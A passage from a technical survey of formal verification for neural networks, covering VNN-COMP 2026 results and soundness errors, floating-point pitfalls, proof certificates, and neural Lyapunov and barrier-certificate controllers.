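Of the 60,000 properties, 2,994 timed out, and those timeouts alone took about 35 days of computing time. They also make some comparisons impossible. For example, the results don't show which of the two networks in the first two rows is more robust. The wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but if all the properties that timed out are true, its real figure is 74.61%, compared with 72.62% for the normal network.

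Certified accuracy is well below standard accuracy in every row, even if every timeout counts as a success. Training for robustness to larger changes also lowers standard accuracy. The CIFAR-10 networks trained for changes of 8/255 misclassify more than 40% of the unchanged images.

### Complexity and decidability

Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, as the previous section mentioned. The problem is in NP because, given which neurons are active, a linear program can quickly confirm that a violation exists. It is as hard as any problem in NP because a SAT formula can be turned into a network. The competition's SAT ReLU benchmark contains such networks, each with a single hidden layer.

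Take the formula "(p or q) and (not p or r)" from the first section, and let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. Each clause becomes a neuron that outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true:

ReLU(1 − p − q) and ReLU(p − r).

The first output of the network, y₁, is 1 minus the sum of these neurons, so it reaches 1 only if every clause is true. But the inputs of a network can also be fractions, and these can make an unsatisfiable formula look satisfiable. For instance, p = q = ½ gives 0 for all four of the clauses (p or q), (p or not q), (not p or q) and (not p or not q), which can't all be true. A second output, y₂, therefore adds up

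ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1)

for every variable x. For x between 0 and 1, this expression is 0 only at 0 and 1. The formula is satisfiable exactly if some input gives y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore also be fast on every SAT problem.

This result is about the worst case. The benchmark has 100 random formulas with up to 100 variables, and four tools settled all of them.

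Sigmoid networks raise the more basic question of whether any algorithm can decide every verification problem. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), is a smooth function that rises from 0 to 1. Alfred Tarski asked whether an algorithm can decide every statement about real numbers that contains addition, multiplication and the exponential function. Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie showed in 1996 that one exists if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory, is true. In 2023 Omri Isac, Yoni Zohar, Clark Barrett and Guy Katz linked the decidability of verifying networks with sigmoid-like functions to Tarski's question.

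In practice, this matters little. A verifier can enclose a sigmoid between straight lines and tighten the enclosure as much as necessary by splitting. It can then run forever only on properties that hold with no margin. One competition benchmark includes sigmoids and combines a digit classifier with a network that distorts the images. Six tools settled all 72 of its instances.

For transformers, Marco Sälzer, Eric Alsmann and Martin Lange proved that an even simpler question, whether any input makes the network accept, is undecidable in general. Their proof relies on exact arithmetic and inputs of unlimited length. With fixed-width numbers, as on real computers, they found cases where the problem is decidable but extremely hard. Neither result rules out checking a small region around one input of fixed length, as the competition does.

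### Properties beyond local robustness

Many instances in the competition concern local robustness, but some ask other questions:

- Does a network that predicts where a record is stored in a database stay within a given error?
- Does an object detector keep at least one correct box around an object when the image changes slightly?
- Do predicted settings for a power grid stay within a tolerance of its physical limits?

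Other benchmarks check certificates for neural controllers.

Users state these queries in a language called VNN-LIB. Version 1.0 is a small subset of SMT-LIB and can't refer to two networks, refer to the same network twice, or relate a network's output to its input. In one benchmark, the property to verify is that a controller that steers an aircraft on the ground stays close to a linear function of its inputs. To state this property, Ali Arjomandbigdeli and Bak had to add a connection that copies the network's inputs to its output.

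VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, removes these limits and allows nonlinear conditions. Users can now state, for example:

- **Monotonicity:** if x ≤ x′, then f(x) ≤ f(x′), which requires two runs of the same network.
- **Agreement:** f(x) and g(x) never differ by more than 0.1, where g might be a compressed version of f.

*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Daggitt, 2026) also gives the language a precise syntax, a type system and a formal meaning. In version 1.0, the meaning of a query depended on ONNX, the file format for the network, whose definition is informal and keeps changing. Version 2.0 specifies only the minimum that a network format must provide, so it doesn't depend on any particular version of ONNX.

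Four benchmarks in the 2026 competition were available only in the new language. Each had 50 instances, and α,β-CROWN settled all 200. One of these benchmarks tests ACAS Xu networks for monotonicity, and four tools found counterexamples in all 50 of its instances.

Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, describe a tool that handles video classifiers and networks that work on graphs such as power grids. It can check fairness, for instance whether a credit decision stays the same when only a sensitive attribute changes. It can also check the effect of changing the weights instead of the input. Storing weights with 8 bits rounds each one by up to about 0.2% of the layer's range. For a classifier of handwritten digits, NNV3 proved that rounding errors of this size in one layer could not change the answer for 69 of 100 images, compared with 13 for an earlier method.

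For networks too large for exact analysis, NNV3 offers a statistical alternative called conformal inference. It runs the network on random samples from the input region and computes a range that should contain the output with a chosen probability. The computing time depends only on how long the network takes to run. But the guarantee applies to randomly drawn inputs, so a rare violation can remain, and an attacker could look for it.

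### Transformers and language models

A transformer represents its input as a list of vectors, one for each word fragment or image patch. Its attention layers take inner products of these vectors to determine how much each vector influences the others. Both factors in these products depend on the input, whereas in a ReLU network one factor is always a fixed weight.

Such products are hard to bound tightly. If x and y both lie between −1 and 1, the best linear lower bounds for x·y are −x − y − 1 and x + y − 1. Both give −1 at x = y = 0, where the true product is 0. An inner product sums many such terms, so the errors can accumulate. The softmax function that follows also needs its own relaxation. Huang, Wei and colleagues, in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, propose two kinds of linear bounds for these inner products, with adjustable parameters that help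 tighten them.

The vision transformers in the competition have only two or three layers with three attention heads each, and they classify about 60% of unchanged images correctly. Each color value may change by at most one brightness level. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 instances, which is probably the best guide to what is possible. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200, but the benchmark's creators warn that the benchmark may not expose wrong proofs, since it contains almost no properties with known counterexamples.

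safeNLP is the competition's only language benchmark. It uses sentences, such as "Are you a robot?" questions to a chatbot, along with rewordings that preserve their meaning. A language model turns each version into a list of numbers, and the verifier checks whether a small classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the smallest box around these lists. The proof does not cover the language model itself, so it applies to a new rewording only if the rewording's numbers fall inside the box.

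Several projects in 2026 tried to verify parts of language models directly. ZonoGPT, from the developers of NeuralSAT, is a set representation designed for large GPT models. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses the verifier CORA to apply zonotopes to language models. Linear layers transform a zonotope exactly, while every nonlinear layer adds an error term, so the method is sound but incomplete.

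*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests whether a finding about a model's internal workings at one input also holds for nearby inputs. It examines single attention layers of GPT-2, a 2019 language model whose smallest version has 124 million parameters. The first-layer test covered 480 queries from five samples, 12 attention heads and eight positions in the text. Linear relaxation gave better bounds than plain intervals on small models, but worse ones in this test. To reach the second layer, the method must track how changes spread through the first, which takes 6,144 gradient computations per input. It keeps the 128 most important directions of change for each word fragment and bounds the rest together.

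*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) restricts the property to a finite set of inputs rather than a continuous region. The method extracts a circuit, the part of a transformer responsible for one behavior, and limits the possible outputs to a few candidate tokens. A solver can then check whether the circuit computes a stated function on every input in the set and whether each of its connections is necessary. The circuit may behave differently on inputs outside the set.

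## When can a verifier's answer be trusted?

If a verifier reports a violation, anyone can confirm it by running the network on the input that the verifier returns. The answer "holds" can't be checked this way, and it can be misleading. The verifier may have a bug, or the deployed network may round its numbers while the proof assumes exact arithmetic. The property may also not be the one the users wanted, which no verifier can detect.

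### Wrong answers in the 2026 competition

In VNN-COMP 2026, eight of the thirteen tools gave answers that the organizers counted as incorrect. The results that Ladner and colleagues published show where the errors occurred:

| Tool | Incorrect answers | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | safeNLP (661) and 16 others |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | safeNLP (86), SoundnessBench (8) |
| nnenum | 58 | safeNLP (54) and three others |
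| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | distorted digits (7), ACAS Xu (3) |
| SobolBox | 2 | cGAN |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

NeuralSAT solved 963 safeNLP instances correctly but scored zero on safeNLP because each incorrect answer carried a 150-point penalty. α,β-CROWN lost first place on SoundnessBench because of a single error.

The table counts missing or invalid counterexamples as errors, along with false proofs. Agate's developer, David Shriver, partly blames its poor result on a last-minute bug in the code that processes counterexamples. Agate got no credit for any counterexample, so this bug probably explains nearly all of its 955 errors.

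The competition can also overlook false proofs. Nobody knows the correct answer to most instances in advance, so when two tools disagree, the organizers accept the violation only if its counterexample is valid. If no tool finds a counterexample, a false "holds" earns full points. SobolBox could give such an answer because it samples a network's outputs, searches for their extremes, and may report "holds" if nothing it finds violates the property. Its developer describes these answers as unsound. It still got credit for nine of these answers on the cGAN image generators, where no other tool proved more than eight properties.

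In a similar case in 2023, Marabou reported proofs for every vision-transformer instance in that year's competition, and no other tool found a counterexample to any of them. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver that Marabou used.

### Benchmarks with known answers

Edoardo Manino built the SAT ReLU benchmark from 100 random 3-SAT formulas, which have three literals in every clause. Half of the formulas are satisfiable. The encoding from the previous section turns each formula into a network whose property holds exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable, so a tool that reports "holds" for a satisfiable formula must have a bug. But these networks have a single hidden layer of ReLUs, so they don't test a tool's code for other kinds of layer.

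SoundnessBench covers more kinds of network. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, planted 206 counterexamples in 26 small networks. Verifiers often run a quick attack before they attempt a proof, and an easy counterexample would end the run there without testing the proof code. The planted counterexamples therefore have to be hard to find. Zhou and colleagues hid them as follows:

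1. They generated random inputs with random labels. For half of the inputs, they chose a counterexample near a corner of the box of allowed changes and gave it the wrong label.
2. They trained the network toward two conflicting goals. It had to give the wrong label at the planted points, but only by a small margin, and the right label at points that attacks had found during the last 300 rounds of training.
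3. They attacked the finished network much harder and kept only the planted counterexamples that these attacks missed.

The remaining counterexamples lie in very small regions. In the two networks that Zhou and colleagues measured, the nearest correctly classified point was on average less than 0.001 from the counterexample, while the allowed changes to the input were 0.5 and 0.2.

The benchmark exposed false proofs by three verifiers. Two of them, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, gave false proofs of robustness for instances of two networks with average pooling, a layer that slides a window across an image and outputs the average of each window. Both tools compute bounds with the same library, auto_LiRPA, which silently returned wrong bounds whenever the window moved by a distance other than its own width. Its developers have since fixed the bug. Agreement between two verifiers is therefore weak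 evidence if they share code.

The third verifier, the 2023 version of Marabou, falsely verified all ten planted instances of one network with smooth *tanh* neurons, and 19 of the 20 in two vision transformers. Marabou's developers suspect its interaction with Gurobi, but the exact cause is unknown. PyRAT, which doesn't support the transformers, returned no false results. No tool returned false results on networks with only convolutional or fully connected layers and ReLUs.

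Kaulen and colleagues note that every SoundnessBench instance in the 2025 competition had a counterexample. An answer of "holds" therefore probably meant the tool had a bug, and a developer who knew this could have stopped the tool from ever giving that answer. The 2026 version also includes properties that are true. Six tools reported proofs that the organizers accepted, and five of those tools had 14 accepted proofs each.

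General SMT solvers have bugs too, such as the ones in primo that random testing missed. ACT, one of the tools in the table, includes a different kind of test, which runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the results fall within the bounds ACT has computed. A value outside those bounds reveals a bug even if nobody knows whether the property is true.

### Rounding errors

Proofs usually treat a network's numbers as real numbers, while the deployed network computes with floating-point numbers, which have limited precision. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, so between 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 and 2²⁵ it can represent only even integers. Take the network

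y = ReLU(x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216,

with x between 0.1 and 0.9. Over the real numbers, y = x, so a verifier can prove that y > 0. In 32-bit arithmetic, x + 16,777,216 rounds to 16,777,216 for every allowed x, and the output is 0. The property is true in the proof and false on every input in practice.

The verifier's own calculations can also contain rounding errors. Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that ignoring these errors leads to false results. They constructed networks that made an incomplete verifier give wrong answers. For a trained network, they also found inputs that disproved a complete verifier's robustness claims, but these were close to synthetic inputs, not to the original test images. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) found counterexamples to certificates for unaltered test images.

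Some verifiers account for their own rounding by widening every interval slightly, so that it is sure to contain the exact real-number result. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove in *No Soundness in the Real World* that this is not enough. In the example above, the exact output lies between 0.1 and 0.9, but the deployed network outputs 0, which a correct interval need not contain. The order of operations also matters. A program that first subtracted one large number from the other would get the right answer. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the order and precision of operations on the machine running them, and used these networks to get wrong answers from every verifier they tested.

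*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) demonstrates that even a formally verified program that calculates with exact fractions can issue false robustness certificates. The program computes an upper bound L on how fast the network's scores can change as its input changes. If the top class leads every other class by more than L·ε, then in exact arithmetic no input change of size up to ε can alter the classification. L is usually larger than necessary, but this safety margin does not always absorb the network's rounding errors.

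A verifier's certificate can be wrong. On three ordinary image classifiers, Murray found counterexamples to certificates, but only for changes of about 0.000002 or less. For changes of the usual size, between 0.141 and 0.3, a search among images near the certified test images found none. Murray then altered the networks much as in the example above, adding a million or more to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracting the effect afterward. The altered digit classifier was still 98.33% accurate, compared with 98.40% before, and the program certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. The search refuted 24 of these certificates. On the altered CIFAR-10 classifier, it refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%. Relying on this kind of certificate is therefore risky if the network comes from someone who might have tampered with its weights.

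Murray requires a larger lead, one that exceeds L·ε plus a bound on the rounding error anywhere in the region. Murray proved the theory in the proof assistant Rocq. The resulting certifier takes milliseconds per input and rejected every certificate that a counterexample had refuted. It lost few valid certificates except on CIFAR-10, where measuring the network's behavior before deployment recovered most of the loss. ERAN, an older tool that also accounts for rounding, lost most of its certificates on most of the networks at 32-bit precision. Murray's method covers fully connected networks with ReLU or similar functions. It assumes that every operation rounds to the nearest number, and the certifier's code is unverified.

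Rounding also makes some counterexamples hard to judge. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by no more than a small tolerance. Suppose a network computes y = x, with x at most 1, and the property to verify is that y never exceeds 1. The property holds, but a tolerance would admit x = 1.00001 as a counterexample. One tool could prove the property and another could refute it, and both answers would be accepted under the rules.

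In 2026, the organizers therefore required the input to satisfy its constraints exactly. They ran the network on that input with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime and checked the output. If the output violated the property exactly, the counterexample was valid and proved any "holds" answer wrong. If the output missed a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool still got full points but no other tool lost any, so two contradictory answers could both earn points. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise because the ONNX Runtime run also uses rounded numbers.

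### Proofs that a small program can check

Most verifiers are too complex to prove correct. A verifier can instead produce a proof each time it answers "holds", and a much simpler program can check that proof.

For linear constraints, the proof is a list of numbers called Farkas coefficients. The checker writes every constraint with ≤, multiplies each one by its coefficient, which must not be negative, and adds them up. If the variables cancel and the right-hand side is negative, the constraints contradict each other. The constraints x ≥ 3, y ≥ 0 and x + y ≤ 2 from the simplex example become

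−x ≤ −3, −y ≤ 0 and x + y ≤ 2.

With the coefficients 1, 1 and 1, they add up to 0 ≤ −1. Such coefficients exist whenever linear constraints contradict each other.

A network also needs case splits. Take the neuron h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) again, with both inputs between 0 and 1. To prove that h₁ never exceeds x₁ by 0.1 or more, the verifier assumes the opposite, x₁ − h₁ ≤ −0.1, and splits on the neuron:

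- **Active:** h₁ − x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, −x₂ ≤ 0 and x₁ − h₁ ≤ −0.1 add up to 0 ≤ −0.1.
- **Inactive:** h₁ ≤ 0, −x₁ ≤ 0 and x₁ − h₁ ≤ −0.1 add up to 0 ≤ −0.1.

The certificate is a tree with one split and a list of coefficients at each of its two leaves. The checker confirms that the split covers both cases and that the sum at each leaf is a contradiction. This check doesn't depend on how the verifier found the coefficients or selected the split.

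Certificates for real networks also contain lemmas, which are bounds the verifier derived during its search. For example, if h = ReLU(z) and h ≤ 5, then z ≤ 5. Each lemma needs its own coefficients and a rule about ReLU. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) point out in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* that such proofs tend to be extremely large. The tree can have exponentially many leaves, and the verifier stores every lemma in case the proof needs it.

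Their method removes the unnecessary lemmas. In their toy example, three neurons have outputs f₁, f₂ and f₃, which are never negative, and b₃ is the input to the third neuron. The network's output is y, and the negated property is y ≤ −1. The verifier learns two lemmas, f₂ ≤ 0 and b₃ ≤ 0, then derives the equation

−f₁ + b₃ − 2f₂ − 4f₃ + 2y = 0.

This is a contradiction because the left side is at most −2. The argument uses the upper limit on b₃ but not the one on f₂, so the first lemma can be removed. A further step looks for lemmas that the argument uses but doesn't need. Here the original bound b₃ ≤ 1 would still keep the left side at or below −1, so the proof works without the second lemma too. On several benchmarks, the best version of the method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, while adding 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time.

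The checker must also avoid rounding errors. In *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, Gokavarapu (2025) proposes a format in which all coefficients are exact fractions. The checker tests that no coefficient is negative, that the variables cancel exactly, and that the right-hand side is negative. A learned bound comes with coefficients that derive it from earlier constraints. The verifier can still search with fast floating-point arithmetic, because the checker doesn't rely on the verifier's calculations. Gokavarapu also proves that a contradiction between constraints on d variables can always be shown with at most d + 1 nonzero coefficients. The simplex example has two variables and uses three nonzero coefficients.

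Exact certificates protect against bugs and rounding in the verifier, but not against rounding in the deployed network. For example, the network that adds and subtracts 16,777,216 has a valid certificate, but the certified property fails whenever the network runs in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic.

Another approach is to verify part of the verifier. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (2026) does this for the component of the tool VeRAPAk that divides the input region into smaller pieces. The proof covers a model written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The tool itself runs in Python, and only automated tests check its code against the conditions from the proof.

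VNN-COMP does not yet require certificates for "holds" answers, unlike the hardware competition's bit-level safety track. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring them as a longer-term goal.

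## Can a neural controller be trained together with a proof that it is safe?

Researchers have trained neural controllers together with safety proofs for small systems with known equations. They use the same CEGIS loop that found a Lyapunov function for the cart, but the controller and the Lyapunov function can now be neural networks, which the learner fits by gradient descent. Gradient descent doesn't provide a proof, so the guarantee comes entirely from the verifier. Verification is also harder here than in a test of local robustness, because the verifier must check every state in a large region instead of a small box around one input.

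### The conditions

As with the cart, a Lyapunov function V must be 0 at the resting point, and every other state in the region must have V > 0 and V′ < 0. The condition on V′ depends on the controller as well as V, because the controller affects how the state changes. If the controller acts at fixed intervals, this condition becomes V(next state) < V(current state). Developers usually design the network so that V is always 0 at the resting point, for example by defining V as the network's output minus its output at that point.

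A *barrier certificate* proves that a system never enters an unsafe set, whether or not the system comes to rest. It is a function B that is at most 0 at every initial state and positive at every unsafe state, with B′ < 0 wherever B = 0. To become unsafe, a run would have to cross from B ≤ 0 to B > 0, and the last condition prevents this. The states with B ≤ 0 therefore form an inductive invariant.

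### A one-dimensional example

Take the system x′ = x³ + u, with x between −2 and 2. Without the control input u, the state runs away from 0. The controller is u = −kx, and V is a network with two neurons:

V(x) = p·ReLU(x) + q·ReLU(−x).

V is p·|x| when x > 0 and q·|x| when x < 0. V′ is p·|x|·(x² − k) when x > 0 and q·|x|·(x² − k) when x < 0. The learner's loss on each sample is ReLU(−V) + ReLU(V′), which is positive only if V is negative or V′ is positive. The first samples are x = 0.5 and x = 1.

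| k | p | q | Counterexample | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | −0.5 | x = −1 | V = −0.5 and V′ = 0.5 |
| 1.75 | 1 | 0.5 | x = 1.5 | V′ = 0.75 |
| 2.5 | 0.625 | 0.5 | x = −2 | V′ = 1.5 |
| 4.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | none | |

The starting weights have zero loss because both samples are positive and the mistake is on the left. Each of the next two rows comes from one gradient step of size 0.5. The first step corrects q but also lowers k, which is the wrong direction. The last counterexample requires k to be at least 4, and in the table we assume that training ends at k = 4.2. Then x² − k is negative throughout the region, so the verifier finds no violation.

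A run might still leave the region in which V has been checked. The usual solution is to find the largest c for which all states with V ≤ c lie inside the region, and certify only those states. Here V is 0.8 at x = −2 and 1.2 at x = 2, so c is 0.8 and the certified states are those from −2 to 1.33. They form a *region of attraction*, which means that every run that starts there stays there and approaches 0. In this example, runs that start between 1.33 and 2 also return to 0, but this rule doesn't certify those states.

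### dReal and the gap around the resting point

In *Neural Lyapunov Control*, Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020) used this loop to train controllers and neural Lyapunov functions. Their controllers were mostly linear and started from a standard design for the linearized system. V was a network of smooth *tanh* neurons because V′ must exist everywhere, and a ReLU network has kinks where the derivative doesn't exist. The verifier was dReal, an SMT solver for real arithmetic with functions such as sine and tanh.

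Exact solving is undecidable for such formulas, so dReal allows a small error δ in one direction. If it returns "unsatisfiable", the exact formula has no solution and the proof is valid. If it returns "δ-satisfiable", only a slightly loosened formula is guaranteed to have a solution. A counterexample from dReal can therefore be spurious, but this doesn't affect soundness because it only gives the learner an extra sample.

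Near the resting point, however, spurious counterexamples can block the proof. V and V′ are both 0 at that point, so even a correct V satisfies its conditions only by a tiny margin nearby. In the example above, with δ = 0.01, the loosened violation condition V ≤ 0.01 holds for every x between 0 and 0.0167. Chang and colleagues therefore exclude a small ball around 0 from the check. The proof then shows that the system gets close to the resting point and stays close, but not that it settles there exactly.

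The paper describes disturbances inside the ball as physically insignificant. By its formula, the ball's radius was 0.2 for the pendulum and 0.1 for the other systems. That is small for the pendulum, whose checked region had a radius of 6, but it is a fifth of the radius of the two-link robot's region, which was only 0.5.

| System | State variables | Training (s) | Verification (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
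| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 25.5 | 0.6 |
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 36.3 | 0.2 |
| Hovering ducted fan | 6 | 1,455 | 51 |
| Two-link balancing robot | 4 | 6,000 | 458 |

For the last two systems, Chang and colleagues slightly relaxed the conditions after training to avoid numerical problems in dReal. Those two results are therefore weaker than the proofs for the two-variable systems.

### Why the loop may never end

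Each counterexample rules out the current weights, but infinitely many others remain, and gradient descent can get stuck on weights that fail even on known samples. Gradient descent also can't prove that no candidate fits the examples, which the solver-based learners described earlier could sometimes do.

Suppose the control input in the example can't exceed 6 in either direction. Then at x = 2, the state moves outward at a speed of at least 2, whatever the controller does. So no Lyapunov function exists for the whole region, but the learner would keep changing the weights and the verifier would keep returning counterexamples. A person has to notice this and choose a smaller region.

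The tool Fossil stops after a fixed number of rounds. Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2023), in *Fossil 2.0*, tested it on 17 problems, with ten random starts each and a limit of 25 or 100 rounds. It succeeded in all ten runs on 12 problems and in nine runs on four others. On the hardest problem, a barrier certificate for a system with eight variables and no controller, seven runs succeeded, taking about two minutes on average. The other systems had only two or three variables.

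Verification usually took most of the time. On one three-variable problem, successful runs averaged 42 seconds, and training took only 0.03 seconds of that. Fossil can use Z3 or cvc5 instead of dReal, and with these solvers it doesn't need to exclude a ball around the resting point.

Fossil also handles combined requirements. In one case study, a pendulum with two control inputs starts with both state variables between −2 and 2. They must stay between −3 and 3, reach the range from −0.1 to 0.1, and then remain between −0.2 and 0.2. Fossil took 50 seconds to find a controller and the two functions that prove it meets these requirements.

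### Bound propagation instead of SMT

In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) take the compute-intensive verifier out of the training loop. During training, they search for violations with a gradient attack, which takes little compute but can miss some. They then check the finished networks with the bound-propagation verifier α,β-CROWN. If the proof fails, they try a smaller set of starting states.

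They also relaxed the condition to be proved. Earlier methods required V to fall everywhere in a box, including at states outside the final region of attraction. Yang and colleagues choose a level ρ and require only that, wherever V < ρ, V falls and the next state is still in the box. In the one-dimensional example, with short time steps and ρ just above 1.2, this certifies the whole range from −2 to 2. For a quadrotor, the attack always found a violation under the old condition, so the change was essential.

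| System | What the controller receives | Variables | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | full state | 2 | 33 seconds |
| Vehicle following a path | full state | 2 | 39 seconds |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | full state | 6 | 1.1 hours |
| Pendulum | angle only | 4 | 94 seconds |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | six lidar distances | 8 | 8.9 hours |

In the last two rows, another network estimates the state from the sensor readings, and each estimation error adds a variable. The number of variables is a bigger obstacle than network size, since the controllers had only two to four layers of eight neurons. The verifier splits the state space into boxes, and dividing every axis into ten parts gives 100 boxes for two variables but 100 million for eight.

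Yang and colleagues also found a bug in the code that checked an earlier certificate for a six-variable aircraft model. The check should have covered all states whose largest coordinate, in absolute value, was between 0.1 and 1, but the code applied the lower limit to the smallest coordinate. It therefore skipped every state with any coordinate below 0.1 in absolute value, nearly half of the region. The original developers fixed the bug, but Yang and colleagues found that the corrected code could not finish training on this system.

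Other methods run the verifier during training. In *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2023), branch and bound identifies the parts of the state space where the proof fails, and the learner draws new samples from them. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) extends joint training to systems with random disturbances, where a certificate can guarantee safety only with some probability. Its verification examples have up to five variables.

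### Certificates as competition benchmarks

Two benchmarks in VNN-COMP 2026 test such certificates. One of them, cersyve, covers nine control tasks with two to six state variables, according to Ladner and colleagues. Each task has a pre-trained certificate and a fine-tuned one. The benchmark combines the certificate, the controller and the system's dynamics into a single network with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. The verifier must show that every state the certificate accepts satisfies the safety constraints and leads to a next state it also accepts.

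The other benchmark, LSNC-ReLU, tests whether a controller stabilizes a quadrotor. Its queries cover ring-shaped sets of states, where V lies between two given values. The α,β-CROWN team replaced the quadrotor's equations with a small ReLU network that approximates them, so the queries contain no sines or cosines. More tools can handle these queries, but a proof then applies to the approximation rather than the original equations.

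### The proof covers only the model

Even when the equations come from physics, they may not describe the real machine accurately. In the one-dimensional example, the model's speed at x = 2 is 8 − 8.4 = −0.4, toward the resting point. If the true system is x′ = 1.1x³ + u, the speed is 8.8 − 8.4 = +0.4 and the state moves away, even though the certificate is still a valid proof about the model.

*Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees* (Zhou, De Sterck and colleagues, 2022) studies systems whose equations are unknown. One network learns the dynamics from data, another provides the controller and V, and an SMT solver checks V. Applying the proof to the real system also requires a bound on the learned model's error. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) explains that such methods get this bound from a Lipschitz constant,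 which limits how fast a function can change.

For example, suppose the error in the speed is at most 0.1 at every measured state, no state is more than 0.05 from a measured one, and the error changes by at most 4 per unit of distance. The error is then at most 0.1 + 4 × 0.05 = 0.3 everywhere. At x = 2 the model moves inward at 0.4, so the real system moves inward too. Closer to 0 the model's speed approaches zero, and an error of 0.3 could reverse the motion, so the guarantee again excludes a neighborhood of the resting point. The Lipschitz constant of the real system is also an assumption that a finite number of measurements can't prove.

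### Checking a controller without a certificate

Closed-loop reachability tools take a finished controller and compute a set that contains every state the system can reach. Starting from the set of initial states, they bound the controller's output, enclose all solutions of the differential equations until the controller next acts, and repeat. This works for a controller trained by any method, but it usually covers only a few seconds of operation. Each step also adds a small excess to the set, and an excess of 1% per step grows to a factor of about 145 after 500 steps.

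The annual ARCH-COMP event compares such tools. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe 12 benchmarks and four tools. The table gives the time that three of the tools needed for a proof on some of them:

| System | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 3 s | 3 s | 0.5 s |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | 4 | not proved | 67 s | 825 s |
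| Quadrotor | 12 | 33 s | 58 min | not proved |
| Robot navigation, standard training | 4 | 412 s | 135 s | not proved |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 4 | 2 s | 22 s | 8 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | not proved | no result | not proved |

The two navigation rows show how much training can help. CORA verified the second controller, which was trained on sets of states instead of single points, about 180 times faster than the first. Docking remains unsolved because its safety condition is nonlinear: the speed limit depends on the distance from the target, and speed and distance are both square roots of sums of squares. Balancing a pole on a cart is also difficult because the controller acts 500 times in ten seconds. CORA proved this property only after the range of each initial variable was cut to 40% of its original width, which leaves less than 3% of the original set of initial states.

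The ACAS Xu study checked the networks' advice but not the resulting flight. One benchmark includes the flight by combining nine networks that give vertical advisories with equations for the aircraft's altitude. Assuming that the pilot always responds in the worst permitted way, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved that the aircraft stays more than 100 feet above or below the intruder for one of four initial climb rates. They found violations for the other three.

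The result from the fourth tool, immrax, shows that a modeling choice can change the verdict. The single-pendulum controller updates its output every 0.05 seconds and holds it between updates. The other three tools proved the required property, but immrax models the controller as reacting continuously and found a violation under that model.

Sasaki and colleagues report almost the same verdicts as in 2025, although JuliaReach became several times faster on some problems. No controller had more than a thousand neurons.

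### Repairing a trained network

If a trained network violates a property, a developer can retrain it and verify it again, but the new network may still violate the property. *Provable repair* instead computes new weights that are guaranteed to satisfy it. This is easiest in the last layer, because the output is a linear function of that layer's weights. Each requirement on a listed input becomes a linear inequality in those weights, and solving a linear program either finds the smallest change that satisfies all the inequalities or proves that no change to this layer can satisfy them.

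The network y = a·ReLU(x) + b·ReLU(x − 1), with a = b = 1, should satisfy y ≤ 2.5 for every x between 0 and 2, but its output at x = 2 is 3. The network is linear from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2, so it's enough to check the points 0, 1 and 2. The property holds at 0 for any weights, and at 1 and 2 it requires a ≤ 2.5 and 2a + b ≤ 2.5. The smallest total change to the weights that satisfies both inequalities lowers a to 0.75, and the property then holds over the whole range.

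This repair reduces accuracy on inputs that never violated the property, because every output for x between 0 and 1 falls by a quarter. Lowering b to 0.5 would change the weights more but leave those outputs untouched, so the size of the weight change is a poor measure of the damage. A developer can add constraints that keep the outputs on important inputs close to their old values, but still has to measure accuracy on the other inputs.

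Repairing a controller changes how the system moves, so the old certificate may no longer be valid. *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2026) cites work that repairs both the controller and the certificate using violations observed at runtime. Those observations cover only some of the states, so a proof for the whole region still requires a verifier.

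## What can be guaranteed when a learned component has no formal specification?

The controllers in the previous section mostly worked with speeds, angles and distances, so a formula could state what they had to do. A camera-based system also has to recognize objects, and nobody can write a formula for which combinations of pixels show a pedestrian. Labeled images define the right answer only for those images, which are a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, since a color image of 1,000 by 600 pixels contains 1.8 million values with 256 possible settings each. Local robustness doesn't guarantee correct recognition either, because a network can misclassify a pedestrian in an image and in every slightly altered copy of it.

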